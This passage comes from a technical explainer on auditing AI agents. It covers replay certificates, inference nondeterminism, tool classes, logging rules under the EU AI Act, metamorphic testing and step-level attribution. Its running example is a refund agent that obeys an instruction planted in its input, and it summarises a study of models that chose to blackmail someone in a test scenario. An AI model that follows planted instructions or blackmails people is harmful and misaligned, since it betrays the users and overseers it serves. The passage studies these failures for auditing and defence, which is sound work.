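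The standard the certificate must meet depends on the claim. A claim about whether the agent would have paid on one particular occasion requires exact replay, meaning that with the same random draws the restored run continues identically to the original. A claim about how an edit changes the refund rate requires only that runs from the restored and original states have the same distribution. With fresh draws, runs from the two states should then end in a refund equally often, within a margin chosen beforehand.

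Without the saved position in the random stream, exact replay is impossible, but rates can still be compared because newly drawn tool failures are as typical as the original ones. The comparison becomes unreliable if all the copies share a seed, because a hundred replays would then start with the same sequence of tool failures and contain much less information than a hundred independent runs.

Either kind of certificate requires a lot of testing. If two refund rates are both 80%, an investigator needs about 270 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that they lie within 10 percentage points of each other, and about 1,100 to show that they lie within 5. For exact replay, a perfect result at 24 randomly sampled moments would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's moments were not a random sample. A certificate also covers only what the test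 runs exercised, so if they never call the payment system, a wrong ledger will go unnoticed.

If both arms start from the same restored copy, an investigator can trust the difference between them even if the copy is imperfect, because both arms have the same flaw. That difference applies only to the restored state, however, and the certificate is needed to connect it to the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement reported for any earlier replay method, including Shah's. They have designed a study of language-model agents that would meet their standard, but have not run it.

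### Why temperature 0 does not make a hosted model repeatable

Exact replay also requires the model to give the same reply to the same context. Rounding errors prevent this on most hosted models, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

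Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model computes many sums for each token. The server handles requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides each sum among its cores, and therefore the order of addition. The server would give the same reply to an identical batch, but a customer cannot control how many other people are using the server. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the arithmetic can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different word.

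Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the server took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26, though the researchers had not yet fully optimised the new code.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get this kind of repeatability. SGLang, a widely used serving program, has a deterministic mode based on the same work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The repeatability holds only for a fixed combination of hardware and software, so an investigator who changes the type of chip may get different replies.

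Hosted models may let a customer send a seed, but *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a seed does not guarantee repetition. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds, at temperature 1, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare was reproduced. On a server they controlled, all 34 were. The hosted sample is small, and the service may have ignored the seed. Even so, anyone auditing an agent on a hosted model should plan to compare rates, unless a test on that service shows that it repeats its replies.

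### Tools with irreversible effects

Re-executing the refund run for real would pay the customer again, possibly on every replay. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes that developers declare a class for every tool, based on its effects. A pure tool, such as an order lookup, changes nothing. An idempotent tool, such as one that marks an order as disputed, has the same effect whether the agent calls it once or ten times. Tools in the third class have effects that another call can reverse, such as adding an item to a basket. Tools in the last class have effects that nobody can reliably reverse, such as sending an email or paying out money. A replay should block calls to tools in the last class and record each blocked call.

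The record matters because refusals can distort the result. If the replay software stops whenever the agent requests a refund, and the investigator discards the unfinished runs, none of the remaining runs will include a refund, and the refund rate will be zero in both arms whatever the edit does. In this case, the investigator can avoid the problem by scoring the request itself, setting $Y = 1$ as soon as the agent calls the refund tool with the customer's order number.

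If later steps also matter, the investigator needs a stand-in that accepts the refund call and returns a plausible confirmation. Shah's tool uses stand-ins throughout, so it never makes real payments. The investigator has to reset the stand-in between replays, or the order will already be refunded when the second replay starts. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that stored answers also become unreliable once the agent takes an unrecorded path. It recommends testing any improvement found in simulation on live traffic as well, since the simulator and the grading software may miss the same problems.

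### What a log must contain

An investigator can rebuild only what the log and the saved state preserve. Mahale works backwards from the calculations an auditor would want to do and arrives at a list of twelve requirements, more demanding than Ezell and colleagues' recommendations. Among them are:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each step used;
- whatever outside information a tool read, with the time of reading;
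- the full serving setup, including the type of chip and whether the arithmetic depends on batch size;
- the class of each tool;
- a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that does not itself call a model, so that a judge's random variation does not mix with the agent's.

Mahale also wants software to compute every random draw from a key made up of the run, the step and the number of the replay. The draw at step 7 would then be the same however many draws came before it, so a snapshot would not need to save the random number generator's position. This adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but they can't add it to a run that has already happened. Some ways of sharing random draws between runs require the probabilities from which the model drew each token, which take the most resources to record. When several companies each hold part of a run, they also need a common identifier to put it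 back together.

So far these are requirements on paper. Mahale had no live system to test them on, and no company has tried to meet them.

### When the EU's logging and explanation rules apply

The EU's AI Act requires much less. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. An agent that assesses creditworthiness would, but its provider could comply without logging enough to restart a run. A technical standard on logging is in preparation and may require more.

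These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

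The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is not among the postponed provisions, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects them if an organisation based it on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

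Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people will have a right to an explanation while nobody has a duty to keep the records it depends on. The dates are correct, but the right may have little force during that time. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed, and the exemption for older systems could be read as covering Article 86 too. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list the right among the rules that started in August 2026. Mahale accepts that Article 86, even when fully in force, would not oblige anyone to establish which step of an agent's run caused the decision.

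Once the duties apply, providers will have to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years but its logs for as little as six months. An auditor examining a disputed credit decision a year later may therefore have a full description of the agent but no logs from which to replay the run.

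## Metamorphic testing: relations that should hold between runs

Comparing two arms shows whether an edit changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the behaviour should have changed. In the refund case, removing the planted instruction should make no difference, so a fall in the refund rate reveals a fault. The rate should change when the delivery date is changed from late to on time, and it would be a fault if it didn't. Metamorphic testing means writing down such expectations in advance and checking them automatically.

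### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a way to tell whether its output is right, which software engineers call an oracle. The oracle problem arises when no practical oracle is available. A list of correct answers is one kind of oracle, but often no such list exists. If an agent has to plan a trip or answer a complaint, many different results would be acceptable, and people may disagree about which. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) adds that language models are so sensitive to wording that a thorough test can take millions of inputs, far more than people could label by hand.

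In 1998, the computer scientists T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing a relation between outputs instead. Terragni illustrates the idea with squaring. Few people know the square of 7,316, but it has to equal the square of −7,316. If a program gives different results for the two, at least one is wrong. The test doesn't show which, but it doesn't require anyone to work out the right answer, and the same relation holds for every other number.

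Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation for a program $f$ and two or more inputs as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Whenever the input relation $R_i$ holds between the inputs, the output relation $R_o$ must hold between the outputs. For squaring, $R_i$ is $x_2 = -x_1$ and $R_o$ is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. The tester edits a source input $x_1$ to produce a follow-up input $x_2$, runs the program on both, and reports a violation if $R_o$ fails.

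An agent can produce different outcomes from the same input, so the output relation has to concern rates, such as how often the agent pays a refund. A single pair of runs may violate the relation only because of this variation.

### Invariance and required change

Some relations are invariances, which require the outcome to stay the same. If a customer asks for "a table for two on Friday at eight" in one run and rephrases the request in another, the agent should make the same booking in both.

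Other relations require a change. Suppose a shopping agent with a spending limit of $500 buys a laptop for $450. If the customer lowers the limit to $400, the agent has to buy a cheaper one or none at all. But if the new limit is $460, the purchase should stay the same, provided that the agent's job is to find the best laptop within the limit, because the best one is still affordable. "A lower limit should change the purchase" is therefore too loose to test. If $p$ is the price paid under the old limit $L$, a precise relation for a new limit $L' < L$ is

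$$\text{new purchase} = \begin{cases} \text{the same laptop} & \text{if } p \le L' \\ \text{one costing at most } L', \text{ or none} & \text{if } p > L' \end{cases}$$

### Half a million tests on three language models

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for relations used to test language software and found 191, most of them invariances. They implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The three models they tested, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, date from 2023 and 2024. Their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but the difficulties with the method remain.

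The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. In one violation, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and its answer changed after a paraphrase.

Some of these violations were probably due to chance. One of the 36 relations makes no edit and expects the same answer to the same input, yet it failed in 10% of tests. Changing capitalisation and changing tense also led to violations in 10% of tests, so those edits may have had no effect of their own. Cho and colleagues consider randomness a minor concern because, when they repeated the failed tests, 62% failed in at least six of ten runs. This is good evidence that many violations recur, but a model that often gives different answers to the same question will also keep failing, whatever the edit.

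The team then checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They took about three from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes and requires the answer to stay the same turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". Other false alarms came from the software that compared the outputs. It sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown, and it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I.

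### Relations on the final state of the world

Comparing texts is even less suitable for agents, which can word their replies differently and still do the same thing. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, instead compares the state of the world after each run. An "action metamorphic relation" combines an edit to the task description with a rule about the final states. For most edits, the rule is

$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$$

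where $S_0$ is the starting state, $S_f$ and $S'_f$ are the final states of the two runs, and $v$ is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if not. The agent can take any route to the final state.

Gupta ran 1,280 tests with two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. With Gemini, the agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original task descriptions, and in 141 of 160 (88.1%) when the descriptions contained paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections. Since those runs repeat the same 20 tasks, a few difficult tasks could account for much of the drop.

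These tests avoided the oracle problem because $v$ checks each final state against a known correct result, such as a calendar with the right meeting at the right time. The equation also holds if both runs fail. An investigator without a known correct result would compare $S_f$ and $S'_f$ directly, for instance by looking for the same payment in both ledgers, and would have to decide which differences to ignore, such as timestamps and confirmation numbers.

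By contrast, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, compare only text. They gave seven open-weight models 19 science, mathematics and economics problems in eight versions each, including the original, a paraphrase and one with the facts reordered. They scored each solution on its similarity to a reference solution and counted a response as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was the most stable model, with 79.6% of its responses stable, against 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was more stable, at 64.5% against 27.0% for the smaller one, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that larger models are more fragile.

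They also ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes are due to chance. Text similarity is a poor measure of correctness in any case. Two solutions that differ only in the final number will get nearly the same score, and so will two messages confirming refunds of $40 and $400.

Rewording a task can always change its meaning slightly. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* by changing the agent's tools instead of the task. They present the same set of tools in up to 32 ways, for example by merging several tools into one or by splitting one action into several calls. Their software translates each version's calls back into the original ones and checks that they match.

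The success rate on the same 2,748 tasks ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the version of the tools. It varied by 32 percentage points for each of the two closed models, one of which was OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. These differences can't come from a change in the task's meaning. But some equivalent tools may be harder to use than others. For example, an agent that has to enter each detail of an order in a separate call has more chances to make a mistake.

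Average scores can hide violations of this kind. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same records in four file formats to four document-processing services running on older models. On medical exam questions, Anthropic's service got 55% right from Markdown files and 57% from JSON files, but it gave different answers to 16% of the questions. Across all services and datasets, at least two formats led to different decisions in 41% of cases.

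That figure includes noise, because the services did not always give the same answer to the same file, even at temperature 0. If each run had a 10% chance of departing from the usual answer, at least one run in a group of four would do so 34% of the time. But noise can't explain everything. On one set of health records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV, a format for tables.

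### ReplayLens: relations on an agent's memory

*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies metamorphic testing to an agent's memory of its past results. Each record in that memory contains an action and the score it earned. When a team moves the records to a new database, it may accidentally attach scores to the wrong actions, change the order of the records or rename the actions. ReplayLens makes these changes deliberately, rebuilds the memory from the edited records and asks the agent the same question as before.

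In the simplest example, the first record gives action A a score of 0.9 and the second gives action B a score of 0.1. The agent chooses A. It may have followed the scores, preferred the name "A" or taken whatever came first. All three rules lead to the same choice in the original run, so the edits are needed to distinguish them. The last three columns show which of the original actions the agent would choose under each rule.

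| Edit | Records after the edit | Follows the scores | Prefers the name "A" | Takes the first record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores | A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Move intact pairs | B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | A | B |
| Exchange the names everywhere | B 0.9, A 0.1 | A | B | A |
| Move the names over the scores | B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | A | B |

The last two edits produce identical records, but exchanging the names everywhere also changes the menu from which the agent chooses. "B" then means the action that was called A, so an agent that follows the scores still takes the same action. If only the records change, "B" still means the original B, which now has the high score, so the agent switches to it.

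Swapping the scores should change the behaviour of an agent that is supposed to learn from its results. Renaming consistently should not change it, and neither should moving intact pairs, unless their order carries information. Order can matter if conditions change over time, because the agent should then probably give more weight to recent records.

Some kinds of memory have to ignore order. Suppose the memory is a sum with one term for each record:

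$$s = s_0 + \sum_{t} \phi(k_t, u_t)$$

Here $k_t$ is the action in record $t$, $u_t$ is its score, and $\phi$ does not depend on the record's position. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so reordering the records while keeping each action with its score leaves $s$ and every later decision unchanged. If the decisions change, the memory does not have this form. Unchanged decisions are weaker evidence, because the memory may have changed without affecting the choices the investigator tested. In a blind test on memories of known design, Xu and colleagues missed one order-sensitive memory for this reason.

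They also trained two memory writers, which are procedures that turn records into memory, to pick the action with the highest total score. One adds up the scores for each action. The other is a small recurrent network, which reads the records one at a time and updates its state after each. In each of five trained pairs of writers, both made identical choices on the unedited test histories and with an empty memory, so an accuracy test would rate them equal. Moving intact pairs never changed the choices of the adding writer, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the network's. During training, each action's records had always stood together, so the network could learn the task without learning that order is irrelevant.

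Hosted models also need a correction for random variation. Xu and colleagues query the model twice with each version of the history and calculate the excess difference $\Delta$ from the answers, as for paired runs. If the model answers A twice to one version and B twice to the other, $\Delta$ is 1. If it answers A and A to one version and A and B to the other, half the comparisons across versions disagree, but the correction subtracts a half, so $\Delta$ is 0. Xu and colleagues report averages over many decisions.

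GPT-6 Astra chose among four strategies for selecting training data, given 24 records of earlier results. After the correction, swapping the scores changed 81% of its decisions, and moving the names while leaving the scores in place changed 77%. Moving each name together with its score changed none, nor did renaming the strategies consistently. Astra always chose the strategy with the highest average score in the records. Because the test used only 48 sets of histories, a change that had no effect here could still affect decisions in up to 6% of such sets.

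When the records contained no scores, consistent renaming had an effect of 12.5% with descriptive names but almost none with meaningless labels. Descriptive names seem to influence Astra's choice when it has no scores to go by.

In another experiment, Astra received eight earlier results and could check them by running three new trials before submitting a machine-learning model. Swapping the scores of the earlier results lowered the model's score on a final test from 0.62 to 0.36. Random search, also starting from swapped scores, scored 0.44. In a debugging task with 24 bugs, swapping the scores of earlier patches changed Astra's first choice in 60% of runs but its final choice in only 17%. Astra had no reason to doubt the false scores at first, so trusting them was not a fault. Its failure to recover in the machine-learning task is more worrying, because its own trials gave it a chance to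 notice the problem.

Order can also matter because of how the memory stores records. One of the memories held up to 16 records and discarded whichever had arrived first. When Xu and colleagues loaded the same log in a different order, different records survived, and the corrected rate of changed decisions was 57%. Average decision quality fell only from 0.673 to 0.668, so a check of average performance would have shown little difference. An investigator who restores such a memory from an unordered backup may therefore change the agent's behaviour before making any deliberate edit.

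### When the relation itself is in doubt

A violation indicates a fault only if the relation really should hold. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review 93 studies and warn that small differences in wording can change the right answer. In one of their own examples, replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should leave the label unchanged. That is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but not if the system gives a score out of ten.

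The same can happen with the refund agent. Suppose the shop's rules say that the agent "may refund late orders", and a paraphrase says that late orders "qualify for a refund". An agent that pays more often after the paraphrase may have understood both versions correctly. A small shift in meaning can have large effects on an agent's behaviour because a misread instruction can affect all the later actions, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. As a precaution, the auditor can show each version to different people and ask what the agent should do. If the answers differ between versions, the auditor should not expect the agent's behaviour to stay the same.

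An auditor can test an agent that selects job applicants for interview by submitting the same résumé many times under each of two names. Zheng and colleagues describe many tests of this type, in which changing a person's name, sex or age should not affect the result. In one study they cite, a system that bases its answers on retrieved documents violated up to a third of these relations after small demographic changes.

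For squaring, invariance follows from the definition, but nothing in the task of predicting whom an employer will interview implies that names are irrelevant. If the employer has favoured certain names in the past, a model that uses names will predict the employer's choices better. People impose invariance as a norm because they think applicants should be judged on their qualifications. Replay can establish that the interview rate is, say, 12 percentage points lower under one of the names, but this is a fault only if we accept the norm. Other tasks call for other norms. When a system assigns diagnostic codes to medical records, the patient's sex should affect the codes for pregnancy but not those for a broken wrist.

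An agent that passes the name-swap test may still discriminate, because it could infer an applicant's sex or background from a school or club, which the test leaves unchanged. If an agent fails the test, the auditor doesn't know which trait it responded to, because a name can suggest age and social class as well as sex and ethnicity.

An agent can also satisfy a relation by being wrong every time. An agent that refunds every order, for example, will pass the test with the planted instruction. Cho and colleagues had the correct answers to their test questions, so they could count such cases. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests. In 27% of all tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, so the relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers.

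Relations that require a change catch some of these errors. The agent that refunds everything will fail when the auditor changes the delivery date so that the parcel arrived on time. But even several relations together may not be enough. A program that should compute $x^2$ but returns $|x|$ satisfies $f(-x) = f(x)$. It fails $f(2x) = 4f(x)$, because doubling $x$ only doubles $|x|$. A program that returns $3x^2$ satisfies both relations, so the tester needs a known answer, such as $f(1) = 1$, to find the error. Similarly, an agent that refunds three times what the customer paid when a parcel is late could still ignore planted instructions, refuse refunds for parcels that arrived on time and double the refund when the price doubles. To catch it, the auditor has to know the right amount for at least one late order.

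## Measuring how much one step mattered

A metamorphic test may reveal that an agent follows planted instructions, but not which step of the run went wrong. To find the step, an investigator can return to one of the agent's own actions and have the agent choose again. If the outcome changes, it depended on what the agent happened to do from that point on, but it is hard to attribute the change to one step.

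### Redrawing one action

To resample step $k$, the investigator keeps everything before it as recorded, draws a new $a_k$ from the same model with the same settings, and lets the agent continue to the end. Shah's tool does this $K$ times for each step. If $x$ of the $K$ replays end in a refund, the estimated refund rate is $\hat p_k = x/K$, and the estimated effect of step $k$ is

$$\hat p_k - y$$

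where $y$ is the outcome of the recorded run. If the recorded run ended in a refund, $y$ is 1, and an effect of −0.8 means that 80% of the replays ended without one.

The tool gives two intervals for each step. For the refund rate it uses the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p_k + \frac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{K} + \frac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{K}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If 4 of 20 replays end in a refund, the 95% Wilson interval for the refund rate runs from 8% to 42%. The Wilson interval is more reliable than simpler formulas when the rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, if none of the 20 replays ends in a refund, a simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

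The tool uses a bootstrap interval for the effect itself. It draws many random samples, with replacement, from the replay outcomes, recalculates the effect for each sample, and takes a range that covers 95% of the results. More replays narrow both intervals, but $y$ is still the outcome of a single run.

### Why irrelevant steps appear to matter

When the agent continues from a redrawn step, it also makes all its later choices again. Suppose the refund agent pays in 80% of runs with the planted instruction, and only the decision at $a_2$, not the lookup at $a_1$, affects whether it pays. If an investigator redraws $a_2$ many times, 80% of the replays end in a refund, so the effect is −0.2. Redrawing $a_1$ also gives −0.2, because the agent looks up the order again and then makes the decision again, so the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision.

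Shah points out this problem and proposes a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose interval still excludes zero. In the refund example, redrawing the refund call at $a_3$ has almost no effect, so the rule selects $a_2$. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step model in which only the middle step mattered, and the rule selected that step.

### A chain of four coin flips

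Mahale uses a chain small enough to work out by hand to show how serious the problem is. The chain's steps are numbered 0 to 3, and each has the value 0 or 1.

- Steps 0, 1 and 2 are fair coin flips.
- Step 3 copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.
- The outcome is $y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$.

Step 1 could retrieve a document, and step 3 could be a tool call that normally follows the document's recommendation. Steps 0 and 2 affect nothing. In the recorded run the values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so $y = 1$.

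Mahale defines two total effects of redrawing step $k$. In both, $a'_k$ is a new draw from the agent's own policy. The first lets all later steps use fresh random draws:

$$\text{TE}_{\text{fresh}}(k) = E\big[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\ \text{fresh later draws}\big] - y$$

The second makes the later steps reuse the random draws of the recorded run:

$$\text{TE}_{\text{same}}(k) = E\big[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\ \text{original later draws}\big] - y$$

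With fresh draws, redrawing step 0 also redraws steps 1 and 3. Each has a 50% chance of being 1, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect. If the investigator redraws step 2, step 1 keeps its value of 1, and step 3 copies that value 90% of the time. The average outcome is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$, so the effect is −0.05. Redrawing step 3 has the same effect as redrawing step 2.

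With the original draws, redrawing step 0 or step 2 doesn't change the outcome, so both effects are exactly zero. If step 1 changes to 0, step 3 copies it as before and the outcome falls to 0. This happens in half the redraws, so the effect of step 1 is −0.5. Step 3 has no later steps that could affect the outcome, so its effect is −0.05 under both definitions.

| Step | Role | Fresh later draws | Original later draws |
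|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The matches in the column for fresh draws occur in every run. Redrawing either step 0 or step 1 brings the average outcome back to 0.5 whatever the recorded values were, so both effects equal $0.5 - y$. Steps 2 and 3 also always match. Therefore, no threshold on effect size can separate the retrieval from the irrelevant step before it, however many replays the investigator runs.

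Reusing the random draws from the original run separates the effect of editing a step from the effect of chance. This is harder with a language model than with coin flips, because the edit changes the probabilities from which the model samples its tokens.

### Comparing with a placebo instead of the recorded outcome

The false effects arise because the later steps vary across the replays but are fixed in the recorded run they are compared with. Comparing the replays instead with a placebo arm, where the agent repeats its original $a_k$ and then makes all its later choices again, removes this difference even with fresh draws.

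Let $V_k$ be the average outcome when the agent continues from the recorded history up to and including step $k$, and let $V_{-1}$ be the average for runs from the very start. The effect of redrawing step $k$, compared with the placebo, is then

$$V_{k-1} - V_k$$

On Mahale's chain, the average is 0.5 at the start and after step 0. It rises to 0.95 after step 1, stays there after step 2 and reaches 1 after step 3. The effects of redrawing the four steps are therefore 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05. The irrelevant steps have zero effect, and the effects add up to −0.5, the difference between an average run and the recorded one.

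The placebo arm needs hardly any extra replays. Keeping step $k$ and redrawing everything after it is the same as redrawing from step $k+1$ onward, so one set of replays from each point in the run is enough for all the comparisons.

Several groups use this kind of comparison. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures how much a step lowers the probability that the agent succeeds when resumed. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference to reward individual actions when training search agents. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to single sentences in a model's written reasoning, comparing the answers from 100 continuations that keep a sentence with those from 100 that replace it.

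In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) show how much the placebo matters. They tested agents in a simulated back office of an online shop, restored 62 failed runs, each at a randomly chosen step, and had the agent repeat its original action. The agents then succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations, although nobody had changed anything. Compared with a placebo, the effect was −0.6 percentage points, which is consistent with zero.

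### Two answers to "which step?"

Mahale also applied Shah's point-of-commitment rule to 60 random runs of the chain, and it selected step 3, the tool call, every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original draws selected step 1, the retrieval, in 52 runs and step 3 in the other eight. Step 3 is the expected choice when it does the opposite of step 1, because redrawing step 3 then changes the outcome more than redrawing step 1 does.

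Mahale considers both answers valid because they address different questions. The point-of-commitment rule identifies the last step at which choosing again could still have changed the outcome. A developer deciding where to require human approval needs to know this, because approval after that step would come too late. The effect under the original draws shows which step's own action made the difference. A developer deciding what to repair will usually care more about this effect, since improving a tool call helps little if the call carries out a bad recommendation.

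If a report names only "the step that caused the refund", readers can't tell which of the two the investigator looked for. On this chain, the distinction would matter in seven runs out of eight.

The step that the point-of-commitment rule selects can also depend on the number of replays. In the run above, redrawing step 3 changes its value only 10% of the time. With 20 replays per step, that is about two changes, which is usually too few for a bootstrap interval to exclude zero, so the rule will usually select step 1. With 100 replays, it will almost always select step 3. An investigator can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect has to be to count.

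Bogdan and colleagues found a similar contrast in a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, sentences containing calculations changed the answer most. When they resampled sentences and let the model continue, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects. A calculation may lead the model to its answer, but if an earlier plan already made that calculation likely, resampling will usually produce it again.

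### When an effect of zero is misleading

An irrelevant step has an effect of exactly zero under the original draws, but so can a step that matters. Suppose that step 3 in the recorded run did the opposite of step 1. With the original draws it will do so again in every replay, so $a_3 = 1 - a_1$ and

$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,(1 - a_1) = 0.5$$

The value of step 1 then makes no difference to the outcome, because its direct influence and its influence through step 3 cancel. For instance, a retrieved document might support a payment but also prompt a later check that blocks it. This cancellation happens in about one in ten runs of the chain. The effect with fresh draws is also zero, because the recorded outcome of 0.5 happens to equal the average.

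Exact cancellation requires the two influences to be equally strong, and it never occurred when Mahale gave them unequal weights. Partial cancellation is probably more common in practice, and it can make an important step look minor. The placebo comparison avoids the problem on this chain, since step 1 raises the average outcome from 0.5 to 0.95 whatever step 3 does later. However, that average describes step 1's usual contribution, and changing step 1 in this run would not have changed the outcome.

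A measured effect can also be zero because the step never varies. If step 3 always copies step 1, redrawing step 3 always gives the same action, and the effect is zero even though half the outcome depends on step 3. Mahale therefore recommends reporting a change rate next to each effect, the share of redraws that produced a different action. When the change rate is zero, a zero effect is not evidence that the step had no influence, because the investigator never saw what a different action would do.

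Resampling can miss the influence of a consistent fault. An agent that decides to refund every order will make the same decision in every redraw, so resampling shows no effect at the decision that most needs repair. To measure that decision's influence, the investigator has to force a different action, such as a refusal. When the step is a sentence, a redraw may change the wording but keep the meaning. Bogdan and colleagues discard replacement sentences whose meaning is too close to the original. This sharpens the contrast but can require many more replays if the model rarely produces a sentence with a different meaning.

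Shen and colleagues measured how often redrawing one action affects a search agent's score. At each of 294 points in the agent's runs, they redrew the action and then continued at temperature 0, so that later steps added little or no randomness. At more than half of the points, redrawing had almost no effect on the score. At about 10%, the standard deviation of the score exceeded 0.4, on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 1. Redrawing tended to matter more at points where the agent's choices varied more. This is partly built into the measure, because redrawing cannot have much effect where the agent always takes the same action.

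Replay can also underestimate a step's effect because the agent makes up for its loss. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled sentences in the reasoning of four models that had decided to blackmail someone in a test scenario. The models often restated a replaced sentence later in other words. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When Macar and colleagues counted only replays in which the content never returned, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important.

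Selecting only replays without a plan to blackmail introduces its own bias. A model that goes on to blackmail someone usually writes down a plan first, so replays without one are mostly those in which the model chose something else, for whatever reason. Removing the plan may have changed the decision, or the model may have written no plan because it had chosen to do something else. The larger effect is better read as an upper estimate than as a correction of the smaller one.

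### Failures that need two errors

Some failures occur only if two steps both go wrong. In Shah's three-step example, only the first two steps (0 and 1) affect the outcome, which is bad only if both go wrong. The paper's numbers imply that each goes wrong in 30% of redraws. Both went wrong in the recorded run.

If the investigator redraws step 0 and everything after it, both steps go wrong again in $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of replays, so the effect is −0.91. Redrawing only step 1 leaves the first error in place, and 30% of replays end badly, so the effect is −0.70. The magnitudes of the two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the rate by only 0.91, because adding the effects counts part of the credit twice.

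The placebo comparison gets the total right but divides it unevenly between the two errors. Keeping the error at step 0 raises the rate of bad outcomes from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21. Keeping the error at step 1 as well raises the rate from 0.30 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. The second error gets more than three times as much credit as the first only because it came later.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the influence of order. Let $v(S)$ be the rate of bad outcomes when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. The investigator adds the steps to $S$ one at a time, notes how much each one raises $v$, and averages over all the orders in which this could happen. For a run of $n$ steps,

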